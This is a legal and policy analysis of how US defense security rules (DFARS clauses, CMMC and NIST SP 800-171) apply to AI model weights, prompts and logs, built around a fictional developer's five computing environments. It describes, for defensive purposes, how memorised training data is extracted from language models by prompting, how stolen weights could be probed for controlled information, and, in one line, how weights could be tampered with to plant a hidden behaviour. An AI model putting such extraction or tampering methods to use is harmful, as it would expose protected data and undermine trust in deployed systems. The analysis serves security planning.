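Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested this on published models. They gave each model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact words that follow. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. Given only the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel, it generated nearly the whole book. The researchers conclude that the model's weights in effect contain a copy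 of the text.

Another 2025 paper, *How much do language models memorize?* by Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues, estimated that models of this type can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights, small by current standards, could hold around 450 megabytes. The researchers trained hundreds of small models, some of them on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so any success at predicting it had to come from memory. As the amount of training data grew beyond a model's capacity, the model memorised less about each example and relied more on general patterns.

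Both papers are mainly about training from scratch. Fine-tuning on military records may well carry more risk, because the data set is much smaller and developers often train on it several times. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, which is presumably part of why a very widely copied novel was so easy to extract. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and sensitive details before training, or by limiting how much any one record can influence the weights, though such limits usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

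If a developer fine-tunes a model on maintenance reports that are CUI, and someone with a copy of the weights can make the model recite parts of the reports, then taking the weights amounts to taking some of the reports. It should not matter legally that the weights file is unreadable without a program. The same is true of a compressed archive, and compressing a CUI document does not end the duty to protect it.

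Unlike an archive, which returns every document exactly, a model returns fragments, mixes in invented text and may have kept nothing from a particular report. A developer could try to show that its fine-tuned weights contain no CUI by attempting to extract some. But a failed attempt only shows that those prompts did not work, and a foreign intelligence service with a copy of the weights could keep trying for years.

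### Five examples

The verdicts below assume unclassified information and an agreement that contains the safeguarding clause.

| Information | Covered defense information? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a commercial base model | No | Fairly high; lower if an export control on weights is in force |
| The same model fine-tuned on CUI | Probably | Moderate; high if someone can extract CUI from it |
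| Weights of a model built to order for a weapon system | Yes | High |
| Prompts and logs from military users | Whatever contains CUI | High for that material; low for the status of a whole log |
| Weights of an openly published model | No | Very high |

The narrow reading above applies to the base model, but the conclusion could change if the department's data entered later commercial versions. According to the Bradley lawyers, White House purchasing memoranda from April 2025 prohibit vendors from using non-public government data to train models for purposes outside the contract. A developer that follows this restriction also keeps CUI out of its base model.

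The weights of the model fine-tuned on CUI could count as covered defense information on either of two grounds. The first is that the model has memorised CUI, which can be of any kind, including personnel or medical records. The second applies even if the model has memorised nothing. If the developer fine-tuned it under the contract for a technical military purpose, such as diagnosing faults in a fighter's engine, the weights may themselves be controlled technical information. A model tuned on personnel files to draft routine letters would not meet the second test, so its status would depend on what could be extracted from it.

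The Bradley lawyers come close to the same conclusion by arguing that the outputs of a model trained on CUI may themselves be CUI, and that the lack of policy guidance does not remove the duty to protect them. If the outputs can be CUI because of what the model learned, it is hard to see why the weights that produce them would be exempt. This is an inference from private lawyers' opinion, so confidence is only moderate.

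A developer can limit what it must protect as CUI by choosing a fine-tuning method that leaves the base weights unchanged and produces only a small file of adjustments. Only that file, and any full copy of the model that the developer merges it into, would then need protection.

The case for coverage is clearest when a model is built to order for a weapon system. Suppose a contractor trains a model to recognise targets for a missile, with the department's money and to its specification. The weights are technical information with an obvious military application, and the contractor developed them for the government in performing the contract. The program office would normally restrict their distribution, and ITAR would probably apply too. If the work is unclassified, the weights are almost certainly covered defense information.

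An exception for fundamental research could matter to universities and research laboratories. Under clause 252.204-7000 in DFARS (2025), a contracting officer can determine in writing that a project is fundamental research, which "by definition cannot involve any covered defense information". The safeguarding clause would not cover a model produced by such a project, even though the department had paid for it. A contracting officer is unlikely to make that determination for a missile's guidance system.

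Only some prompts and responses contain covered defense information. An officer who pastes a CUI document into a chat window has sent the developer covered defense information, and the answer will often contain some of it too. The developer's servers usually store such exchanges in the same log as those without CUI, and the developer cannot easily tell them apart without reading the entries. Treating the whole log as covered is the practical course unless the service reliably keeps CUI out.

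The General Services Administration has proposed a clause for its own AI purchases that would avoid this sorting problem. According to Bean Kinney's *AI Guardrails Meet Federal Contracting*, the draft would treat prompts and outputs as government data, including derivative and anonymised forms, and would claim ownership of fine-tuning outputs. Contractors would keep their base models, as Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains. This split resembles the one drawn here between a commercial model and a version adapted for the government, though it concerns ownership, not security. Industry has criticised the draft heavily, and IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) calls its claim to all outputs and runtime logs "commercially unworkable". The Defense Department's safeguarding clause has no equivalent rule,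 so whether it covers a prompt still depends on the prompt's content.

Openly published weights are not controlled technical information, because the definition excludes information that is lawfully available to the public "without restrictions". Stolen weights posted online are not lawfully available, so a leak does not end any protection they already had. Many developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, which makes it debatable whether those weights are available "without restrictions". This should rarely matter, because a company that lets anyone download its own model is not holding it for the government anyway.

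Developers cannot avoid the clause simply by publishing their weights, either. If a contract contains clause 252.204-7000, the contractor needs the contracting officer's written approval to release unclassified information about the contract, unless the information is already public or comes from fundamental research. If a contractor fine-tunes a published model on CUI, the new weights raise the same questions as those of any other fine-tuned model.

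### Who decides, and what happens when nothing is marked

The department is supposed to identify covered defense information before a contract is signed. Under DFARS PGI's *PGI 204.7303-1 General*, part of the department's procedures for its buyers, the office requesting the work tells the contracting officer if it expects the contract to involve such information. The contracting officer then ensures that the work description identifies the information and that the contract requires the contractor to apply markings where appropriate. The revised Part 240 refers contracting officers to a renumbered section, PGI 240.370-4, for procedures on the same subject.

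For a fine-tuning project, the office could list the resulting weights as a deliverable, state that they are CUI and choose a distribution statement. Weights have no page header for a warning, but the label can go on the storage device, the folder or the accompanying documentation. The developer would have to put the same label on every backup, compressed version and intermediate copy saved during training.

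The weights may be covered even if the office does none of this. The definition requires marking or identification only for information that the department supplied. A contractor must protect qualifying information that it develops or uses for the contract, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Under part 2002, a holder of CUI must likewise follow the handling rules even if a marking is missing. The developer therefore has to make the first judgement itself. It can ask the contracting officer, and a written answer that the contract involves no CUI would be good evidence that it acted reasonably, but the definition does not make the officer's opinion conclusive.

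A missing marking has a different effect under the rules on licence rights. Under the Pentagon's new clause, the government is presumed to have unlimited rights in software or technical data that a contractor delivers without a restrictive marking, and the contractor has six months to ask permission to correct the omission. Covered defense information is not unrestricted just because it is unmarked, though a developer used to thinking about intellectual property might assume so.

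CUI marking works badly even for ordinary documents. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported in September 2026 that contractors and defense leaders had complained to the department's chief information officer about inconsistent marking. They recommended mandatory, disciplined marking by government program offices and standard guidance on common types of data. It would make sense for such guidance to include model weights. Until the department writes it, two developers doing the same fine-tuning work for two offices could reasonably reach different conclusions about whether their weights are covered.

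### Weights that are only federal contract information

Weights that are not CUI can still be federal contract information (FCI), which does not have to fit a Registry category or have a military application.

A model fine-tuned for a defense office on routine, non-sensitive records would normally qualify as federal contract information, because the developer generated the new weights for the government under the contract. Most prompts and logs that contain no CUI would also qualify. The commercial base model would not, because the developer made it for its customers in general, and a published model would not either. For weights that do qualify, the developer must meet only the FAR clause's basic requirements, unless covered defense information is also involved.

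## Which of a developer's computer systems are covered

The safeguarding clause applies to the systems that hold the government's information. A developer can therefore have a defense contract without having to meet any department security requirements for the cluster where it trains its best model, as long as none of that information is there.

Take a fictional developer called Larch. Its procurement contract contains the safeguarding clause, the cloud clause and a CMMC requirement. Larch has agreed to run its model for military users and to fine-tune a version on aircraft maintenance records that are CUI. It has five computing environments, none of them classified:

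- a training cluster, where it builds its commercial base model from data it gathered itself
- a commercial service, where businesses and the public use that model
- a government cloud deployment, which runs the model for military users
- an office network, with email and contract documents, a few of which are CUI
- an enclave, a small separated network where engineers fine-tune the model on the maintenance records

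### What makes a system covered

*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* defines a covered contractor information system as an unclassified system that is owned by a contractor, or operated by or for one, and that "processes, stores, or transmits covered defense information". The Defense Department added "unclassified" in a 2016 amendment and described the change as a clarification (Federal Register, 2016).

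An "information system" is any "discrete set of information resources" organised for handling information, which could be a whole data centre or three servers in a locked cage. In practice the company decides where each system begins and ends, and records this in its system security plan, which describes each system, its connections and its controls. Even servers that Larch rents and another company maintains are covered if they hold the department's records for Larch.

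Under the CMMC rule, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), processing includes merely accessing data, and storing includes holding it in a component's memory. A server that loads one maintenance record into memory during fine-tuning therefore counts as handling that information, even if it never writes the record to disk. These definitions formally apply only to CMMC, but the safeguarding clause uses the same terms, and there is no obvious reason to read them more narrowly there.

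Larch's enclave and office network are clearly covered. The government deployment becomes covered when a military user pastes a CUI document into it, if it wasn't already. The training cluster is probably not covered, because it holds Larch's own data and the base weights, which are probably not covered defense information. If a court disagreed about the base weights, the cluster and every server in the commercial service would become covered.

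### Which security rules apply to a covered system

Paragraph (b) of the clause requires "adequate security" on every covered system, meaning protection proportionate to the likelihood and consequences of a loss. Its minimum requirements depend on whom the contractor operates the system for.

If the system is part of a cloud computing service that the contractor operates on behalf of the government, it must meet the requirements of the cloud clause. Larch's government deployment falls into this category.

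If the contractor operates another kind of system for the government, such as a rack of servers on a military base that Larch's staff run for one unit, the security requirements are those specified elsewhere in the contract. If the contract has no other security terms, Larch has only the general duty to provide adequate security.

All other systems, including Larch's office network and enclave, are the contractor's own, and NIST SP 800-171 applies to them. The contractor can ask the department's chief information officer to rule that a requirement does not apply or to accept an equally effective alternative. This could help with a fine-tuning cluster, whose specialised hardware may not run ordinary security software.

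Paragraph (b) also requires further measures when the contractor "reasonably determines" that it may need them because of changing threats or special circumstances. A developer that knows foreign intelligence services want its models might have to conclude that the minimum is not enough. But this requirement applies only to systems the clause already covers.

The clause does not define "on behalf of the Government", and the phrase is hard to apply to AI services. Suppose the department buys ordinary subscriptions to Larch's commercial service instead of the special deployment. Larch operates that service for all its customers, so the argument that it does so on the government's behalf is weak.

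The answer probably does not matter much, because the cloud clause has its own test. DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023) applies whenever a contractor uses cloud computing to provide information technology services in performing the contract, and it defines cloud computing to include commercial software that customers use over a network. Under the printed regulation, contracting officers are to put the clause in contracts for information technology services, including commercial ones. If the department bought subscriptions under such a contract, at least part of the commercial service would fall under the cloud clause.

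### What the cloud clause requires

The contractor must apply the safeguards in the department's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG), unless the chief information officer waives them. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the guide and revises it often. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) is the January 2025 edition of the part for providers. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a vendor's summary, dates the current release to December 2025. The clause normally requires the version in force when the department issued the solicitation, so two developers with similar contracts may have to follow different editions.

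The guide sorts cloud services into impact levels according to the sensitivity of the government's information:

| Impact level | Information |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public or other low-sensitivity information |
| 4 | CUI |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified information in national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

(The department merged levels 1 and 3 into the others years ago.) A service normally needs a provisional authorization from DISA before it can host the department's information at a given level. Larch could build its deployment on a cloud company's authorized infrastructure, but an authorization covers only particular products in particular configurations. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for example, limits the company's authorizations to customers who use a product called Assured Workloads and have a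 paid support plan. Larch's own software for running the model would normally need approval as well.

The impact level depends on what military users will type into the model, not on how valuable the model would be to a thief. Weights in a level 5 deployment get strong protection only because they are on the same servers as the sensitive prompts.

The clause also requires Larch to keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas, unless the data is on the department's own premises or the contracting officer approves another location in writing. Larch may use the data only for purposes the contract specifies, and this restriction continues after the contract ends. Government officials may inspect any facility that holds the data. If CUI or classified information ends up on a system not authorized to hold it, which the clause calls "spillage", Larch must cooperate in cleaning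 it up. The clause also has its own requirement to report incidents.

The clause's restrictions on use limit what Larch can train on. A soldier's prompt is "Government data", and the model's reply is "Government-related data", which the clause defines as material the contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating government data. Larch may use Government-related data only to manage the environment that supports the government's data, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing. Training the next commercial model on military users' conversations would therefore breach the clause.

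The definition of government-related data excludes software code and algorithms "not uniquely applied to the Government data". Larch's base weights are clearly outside this definition, because Larch created them beforehand and uses them for everyone. The definition would probably cover weights that Larch tuned on the deployment's logs.

The cloud clause also reaches further down the supply chain than the safeguarding clause. A contractor must include it in every subcontract that involves "or may involve" cloud services, whether or not the subcontractor will see covered defense information. A developer that hosts a model that another company's military product uses should expect to find the clause in its subcontract. It is less clear whether the clause applies to a developer that only licenses its weights to a cloud company that runs them, because the developer supplies the software and the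 cloud company supplies the service.

### CUI in a commercial chatbot

The safeguarding clause also has a rule for contractors that use an outside cloud provider, and this rule can affect an AI developer that has no defense contract.

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes aircraft parts for the Air Force asks Larch's commercial chatbot to summarize a CUI test report and pastes in the text. The manufacturer is the contractor here, and Larch is its outside cloud provider. A contractor that intends to use an outside cloud provider for covered defense information must "require and ensure" that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. (The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the government's system for approving cloud services, and Moderate is the middle of its main security baselines.) The provider must also comply with the clause's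 paragraphs on reporting incidents, handling malicious software, preserving evidence and helping the department investigate.

A December 2023 Defense Department memo explains what "equivalent" means. According to Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024), the provider must either hold a FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or High, or have an outside assessor confirm that it complies with the whole Moderate baseline. In the second case, the provider gives the contractor a file of evidence that includes its security plan and the assessor's report. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that the assessment is annual and that government assessors will review the file. The National Defense Industrial Association's slides, *DFARS 7012 FedRAMP Equivalency*, add that a provider cannot pass the assessment by promising to fix defects later.

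An authorization covers a specific product, so a developer with an authorized government edition cannot rely on that authorization for its consumer chatbot. The Department of War takes the position in its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that encrypted CUI is still CUI and that a contractor may not store it with a cloud provider that falls below the Moderate standard.

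If Larch's commercial service has no authorization or equivalent assessment, the manufacturer has the legal problem. It could argue that it never "intended" to use the chatbot, since the engineer acted against company policy. That might be a defense under the cloud rule, but the manufacturer would still have to explain why its own controls did not stop the CUI from getting out. Larch has not breached any obligation to the department, because the duty belongs to the manufacturer. Larch's own defense contract does not change this, since the test report is unrelated to Larch's work under that contract.

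The rule affects developers through their customers. A defense manufacturer that wants its engineers to use AI on CUI needs a provider that will accept these terms, which gives developers who want its business a reason to seek authorization. If Larch sought authorization, it would have to secure the servers running the authorized edition and the copies of the weights on them. It would not have to secure its training cluster to the same standard merely because it trained the model there.

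### How CMMC sets the boundary

Before a CMMC assessment begins, the company specifies the assessment scope, which is the set of people, equipment and facilities whose controls will be checked. Each system that will handle FCI or CUI gets an identifier in a department database, and bidders submit those identifiers with their proposals, as Cooley's *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Final Rule Implementing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Contract Clause* explains. While CMMC's second phase is suspended, Larch would normally assess itself, but the same scoping rules apply to self-assessments and outside assessments.

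The rule does not apply to federal information systems that contractors operate on the government's behalf, which appears to exclude Larch's government deployment. For systems that handle only FCI, the scope is simply those systems. For CUI, which requires at least Level 2, the rule sorts everything into five categories:

| Category | What belongs in it | Assessment at Level 2 | At Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
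| CUI asset | Anything that processes, stores or transmits CUI | All 110 requirements | Enclave servers, office file server |
| Security protection asset | Anything that provides security for the assets in scope | The requirements relevant to that function | Firewalls, log-monitoring system, network administrators |
| Contractor risk managed asset | Equipment that could handle CUI but that company policy keeps it off | Review of the security plan, and a limited check if something looks wrong | Office laptops that staff may not use for CUI |
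| Specialized asset | Equipment that can handle CUI but that nobody can fully secure, such as test equipment | Review of the security plan | A diagnostic unit on loan from the Air Force |
| Out-of-scope asset | Anything that cannot handle CUI and provides no security for assets that do | None | Training cluster, commercial service |

The second category often surprises companies because it includes equipment and people that never handle CUI. If Larch's central security team collects the enclave's activity logs on its own servers, those servers are in scope. The logs are "security protection data", a term that also covers configuration files and passwords for the protected environment.

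Outside companies that help run or secure the enclave are in scope if CUI or security protection data is on their equipment. A cloud provider that holds CUI must have a FedRAMP Moderate authorization or its equivalent. If Larch had rented the enclave's servers from such a provider, Larch would still have had to assess its own equipment that connects to the cloud. If a provider holds CUI but is not a cloud company, Larch includes the provider's services in its own assessment. If a provider of either kind holds only security protection data, Larch assesses the provider's services as security protection assets.

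The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) says that an "external" provider can be part of the same corporate group. This matters for AI developers because some sign defense agreements through a government subsidiary. If Larch's subsidiary held the contract and fine-tuned the model on the parent's chips, the parent would be handling CUI as the subsidiary's provider. A pool of chips that teams across the group book on demand looks a lot like a cloud service under the rule's definition, so the parent might need to meet the FedRAMP standard for its own internal cluster.

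The security consultancy TrustedSec's post *CMMC Scope Understanding the Sprawl* calls the sources on scope occasionally self-contradictory. For example, the guide imposes no documentation requirements for out-of-scope assets but also tells companies to be ready to justify excluding them. The guide is not legally binding, so a company should follow the rule where the two conflict.

### Separating the enclave

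Without an enclave, Larch might have to apply all 110 requirements across much of the company. NIST SP 800-171 allows an organisation to limit the requirements to designated components if it isolates them in their own security domain, for instance on a subnetwork behind a firewall.

To keep the training cluster out of scope, Larch has to be able to show that CUI cannot reach the cluster and that the cluster provides no security for the systems holding CUI. It can separate the two environments in either of two ways:

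- Physical separation means that there is no connection at all, wired or wireless, and people move data by hand, for example on a drive.
- Logical separation means that the environments share cables or equipment, but firewalls or similar controls prevent data from passing between them.

According to the Department of War's FAQ, encryption alone does not count as logical separation because it hides the content of data without stopping the data from moving. The enclave may still send properly encrypted CUI across the company's ordinary network equipment without bringing that equipment into scope, provided the two are otherwise logically separated.

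Larch needs a copy of the base weights inside the enclave before it can fine-tune them. An engineer can carry them in on an external drive, so the enclave needs no connection to the cluster. The base weights contain no CUI, so bringing them in requires less care than taking the drive back out.

The engineers can work from ordinary laptops if they use a virtual desktop, a session that runs inside the enclave and is displayed on the laptop. The laptop stays out of scope if it exchanges only video, keystrokes and mouse movements with the enclave. Larch must block copying, file transfer, printing and screenshots of CUI, and engineers must log in with a second factor separate from the laptop, such as a hardware token.

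The office network is more likely to be a weak point than the enclave. AI researchers tend to use the same laptop to read contract files and log in to the training cluster. If that laptop holds CUI and can copy files to the cluster, Larch can no longer claim that CUI cannot reach the cluster. The example assumes that Larch prevents this by having engineers use separate machines for the cluster. It would be simpler to move the few CUI documents into the enclave and leave only FCI on the office network, which would then need to meet only the 15 basic requirements.

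Larch must keep an asset inventory, a network diagram and a current security plan for the parts in scope. Sensible evidence that the cluster is separate would include the firewall rules, a list of everyone with access to both environments and the results of attempts to move a file from one to the other. The rule does not specify what proof is needed, so much depends on whether an assessor finds Larch's explanation convincing.

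The boundary also limits how Larch can use its hardware. Larch may not process CUI on a system it did not identify for the contract, so it cannot borrow a few hundred chips from the training cluster when a fine-tuning job runs late. Adding similar servers inside the enclave's existing boundary, in line with the security plan, does not require a new assessment, but a significant change to the boundary does. The company official who signs the annual affirmation decides whether a change is significant and bears the risk of getting it wrong.

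### The five environments compared

With these separations in place, the position is as follows:

| Environment | Government information | Security rule | Weights present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | None | None | Base weights, including copies saved during training |
| Commercial service | None under Larch's contract | None under Larch's contract; FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent if a defense contractor wants to use it for CUI | Many copies of the base weights |
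| Government cloud deployment | Prompts, files and replies | The cloud clause, at the impact level the department sets | Copies of the base weights and, once Larch installs it, the fine-tuned version |
| Office network | Contract documents, a few of them CUI | NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 2 | Normally none |
| Enclave | Maintenance records that are CUI | NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 2 | One copy of the base weights, and the fine-tuned weights |

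The base weights are in four of the five environments, but the department's security rules apply to only two of those four. A thief who wants the base model would have reason to target one of the other two. Larch may protect the training cluster very well for commercial reasons, but its defense contract does not require it to.

### Shared administrator accounts

Suppose Larch's infrastructure team manages the enclave and the training cluster through one account directory, so the same administrator password gives access to both.

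The directory is in scope because it controls who can enter the enclave, and the administrators are in scope too. The Department of Defense's guide gives "enterprise network administrators" as an example of a security protection asset, and passwords that open the protected environment as an example of security protection data. Larch must assess the directory and the administrators against the relevant requirements, even if no maintenance record leaves the enclave.

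Whether the cluster is also in scope depends on the network. If firewalls still block every connection between the two environments, and the cluster neither stores the enclave's passwords nor runs the directory, Larch has a good argument that the cluster remains out of scope. If an administrator can open a session in the enclave from a machine in the cluster and copy files to the cluster, the argument fails, because the cluster could receive CUI.

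Even then, the cluster would probably be only a contractor risk managed asset. Larch would have to add it to the inventory, the diagram and the security plan, and explain how company policy keeps CUI off it. An assessor would read the explanation and might make a limited check. Nobody would test the cluster against all 110 requirements, so the base weights would gain little protection. If the cluster ran the directory itself, it would be a security protection asset, and Larch would have to meet the requirements relevant to that role.

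The safeguarding clause has a separate test, which is whether a system actually handles covered defense information. The shared accounts alone would not make the cluster a covered system, unless the two environments had become so intertwined that they were effectively a single system.

### Weights copied back to the cluster

Suppose instead that the accounts are separate, but an engineer moves the fine-tuned weights from the enclave to the training cluster to compare them with the base model on Larch's standard tests.

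This is a much bigger change. The fine-tuned weights are probably covered defense information. If so, the cluster now stores such information and is a covered contractor information system. Larch must meet all 110 requirements there, which also protect the base weights on the same machines. Larch could limit the requirements to one part of the cluster only if it had already separated that part from the rest.

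Larch would also be in breach immediately. It did not identify the cluster as a system for CUI under the contract, so CMMC does not allow the file to be there, however secure the cluster is. Encrypting the file would not change its status. If Larch rents the cluster from a cloud company, the company would also need to meet the FedRAMP Moderate standard. The result would be the same if the engineer had copied only a small file of adjustments to the base weights.

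Deleting the file might not be enough, because training clusters routinely copy data to backups and shared storage. Larch would have to find every copy and sanitise the storage. The department accepts properly done cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data, but that works only if Larch had already encrypted the storage. It would have been much easier to bring the standard tests into the enclave and run them there.

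## What the NIST SP 800-171 controls require and how far they would protect weights

If Larch decided that cleaning up its training cluster was hopeless and applied all of NIST SP 800-171 there instead, the weights on the cluster would become a good deal harder to steal. But Larch could meet all 110 requirements and still leave a competent spy several ways to take a two-terabyte file.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal agency that writes technical standards. The enforced version of SP 800-171 is Revision 2, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020), which NIST last updated in January 2021. It has 110 requirements in 14 families, ranging from two in personnel security to 22 in access control. Most of the requirements are brief, as the full list in the Department of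 Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024) shows. For example, one says only "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts" and lets the company choose the method.

CSF Tools' *NIST Special Publication 800-171* reproduces the controls' stated purpose, which is to protect the confidentiality of CUI. Theft of weights is also a loss of confidentiality, so the controls at least have a relevant goal. They only incidentally address tampering, such as an intruder secretly altering the weights to plant a hidden behaviour.

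Requirements about passwords, firewalls and staff screening apply to the system, so they help protect every file on it. Those about encryption and the flow of information mostly mention only CUI. If Larch's base weights are not CUI, Larch can leave them unencrypted on a fully compliant cluster. To assess the list at its strongest, the rest of this discussion assumes that Larch treats all its weights as CUI.

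### Who can reach the weights

Larch must limit access to authorized users, authorized devices and processes acting for those users. It must also follow "least privilege", giving each person and program only the access that the work needs. It must separate duties so that one person acting alone can do less harm. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024), which explains each requirement with non-binding examples, describes one administrator creating a new employee's account and another granting it access to CUI.

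Least privilege is fairly easy to apply on a serving cluster, because the serving software has to read the weights but hardly any people do. It is harder on a training cluster, where researchers constantly load, modify and compare models using programs that usually run with the researchers' own access rights. Larch could let them run experiments through an interface that never gives them the weight file, but Revision 2 doesn't require this. Larch decides what access its researchers need, and if it can justify letting 500 of them read the weights, it can comply even though all of them could copy the weights.

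Multifactor authentication means proving identity in at least two different ways, such as with a password and a hardware token. Revision 2 requires it for administrators however they log in, and for everyone else who logs in over a network, which on a cluster is nearly everybody. Larch also has to verify the identities of thousands of automated jobs, but these start without a person present to use a hardware key. They identify themselves with stored certificates or digital tokens instead. Someone who steals the token of a job that reads weights can often do whatever the job can.

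Larch must also screen people before they get access to a system containing CUI. In the Department of Defense's example, a company runs criminal background and credit checks. Larch decides how thorough the screening is, and it need not resemble a security clearance investigation. Larch must cut off people's access when they leave and train staff to recognise signs of an insider threat.

These measures would have done little to stop Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. Ding already had legitimate access, and a background check at hiring cannot detect a plan that someone forms later. According to prosecutors, he pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

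### Where the weights can go

Besides controlling who can read information, Larch has to control where it flows. It has to identify approved sources and destinations, write rules for movement between them, and enforce the rules with equipment such as firewalls. A sensible rule for weights would let them move only from training storage to a release server, and from there to the serving machines.

Training makes this harder because the software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and teams move those between clusters for testing. Inspecting outgoing data doesn't help much either. The guide mentions filters that search for keywords, but a weights file contains no words, and a thief can encrypt it or split it into thousands of pieces. The amount of data leaving is a better clue, because weights files are very large.

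The network requirement closest to what protecting weights calls for is "deny by default", which means Larch must set its firewalls to block all incoming and outgoing traffic except connections it has specifically approved. On a training cluster, researchers will want exceptions for downloading software packages and data. A serving cluster has to receive requests from the internet and return answers, but under another requirement Larch must put publicly reachable machines on a separate part of the network, so the servers holding weights can sit behind them.

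The protection depends on which exceptions a company allows. In the Department of Defense's example, a company building a new environment for CUI blocks all traffic, then makes an exception for outbound web traffic. That ordinary choice would probably satisfy an assessor, but it would also let an intruder inside the network upload the weights to a website. Larch might notice, because it must monitor outbound traffic for signs of attack, but the requirement sets no limit on how much data may leave.

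Larch must control which removable drives people can connect and ban any without an identifiable owner. It can disable USB ports or put cages over them. When a drive containing CUI travels outside a controlled area, Larch must track it and normally encrypt it. These rules suit a data centre, since almost nobody there has a good reason to plug in a personal drive. Keeping track of the cluster's own disks is harder. They fail regularly, and any of them may hold part of a checkpoint, so Larch must wipe or destroy each one before discarding or reusing it.

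### Encryption

Any encryption Larch uses to protect CUI must be "FIPS-validated" (FIPS stands for federal information processing standards). An accredited laboratory must have tested the specific software or hardware module that performs the encryption, even if the algorithm is already approved. The guide says this requirement applies to CUI stored or sent outside the protected environment, so Larch may use other encryption inside it.

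Encrypting weights on disk or between data centres is routine. Encrypting the links between accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations, is harder. Training sends enormous amounts of data across these links, and a validated encryption module may not exist for the equipment or may slow it down. Revision 2 accepts physical safeguards in place of encryption for data in transit, so Larch could rely on a locked hall to protect data on cables that never leave it.

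Other industries with specialised hardware have had the same difficulty. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a healthcare company complained that makers of medical devices generally do not support validated modules, and that modifying the devices can void their warranties. The scoring rules count an "enduring exception" as met if the security plan describes it along with any measures that reduce the risk. It is unclear how readily an assessor would accept one for a cluster of accelerators.

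### Logs and incident response

Larch must keep activity records that let it investigate unauthorized use and trace actions to individual users. It must review the records, connect related events across them, and protect them from tampering. Only some administrators may manage the logging.

A theft from a training cluster can look like normal work, because many machines read the weights every time a large job starts, and one more read by an authorized account is unremarkable. Teams also tend to run jobs under shared accounts, which makes it hard to tell who did what. Serving machines load the weights when they start and then rarely read the file again, so an unexpected copy should stand out if Larch records such reads. Revision 2 largely lets the company choose which events to record.

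Larch also needs a tested incident response plan that covers everything from detection to recovery. Speed matters more for weights than for most secrets. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy, and Revision 2 doesn't require staff to be on duty around the clock. Containing the theft may mean disconnecting a cluster in the middle of an expensive training run, so Larch should decide beforehand who can authorize it. Recovery does little once the weights have been copied, because the company can't make the stolen copy useless the way it can by changing a stolen password.

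### How the department scores a company

The department devised its scoring method before CMMC took its current form. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) is an early version. A company starts at 110 and loses points for each unmet requirement, in amounts that eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* now lists:

| Requirements | Number | Points lost for each |
|---|---|---|
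| Failure could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI | 42 | 5 |
| Failure has a specific and confined effect | 14 | 3 |
| Failure has a limited or indirect effect | 51 | 1 |
| Multifactor authentication and validated encryption | 2 | 5, or 3 if partly in place |
| System security plan | 1 | None, but no assessment can go ahead without it |

The deductions total 313, so a company that has a security plan but meets no other requirement scores −203. Only the two requirements in the fourth row allow partial credit. For example, flow control has five objectives for an assessor to check, and a company that fails any one of them fails the requirement.

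Suppose Larch assesses its enclave and finds these gaps:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| No control over removable drives | 5 |
| Nobody connects related events across the logs | 5 |
| Some engineers got access before screening | 3 |
| Multifactor authentication covers only administrators and remote users | 3 |
| Larch encrypts CUI, but with a module that no laboratory has validated | 3 |
| No defined rules for the flow of CUI | 1 |
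| No test of the incident plan | 1 |

Larch loses 21 points and scores 89. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025), a set of official slides, gives 88 as the minimum passing score but adds that a company must fully meet the critical requirements. The missing control over drives is therefore enough to make Larch fail.

The point values are a poor guide to the safety of weights. A company loses one point for failing to define where sensitive files may travel but five for failing to authorize wireless connections, even though a training cluster may have none. These values make sense for a typical defense supplier with an office network and some engineering drawings, but Larch could improve its score considerably without making its weights much safer.

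### Why Revision 2 still applies

NIST replaced Revision 2 with Revision 3 in May 2024 (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024). Ordinarily that would have changed contractors' duties almost at once, because *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* requires the version in effect when the department issues the solicitation.

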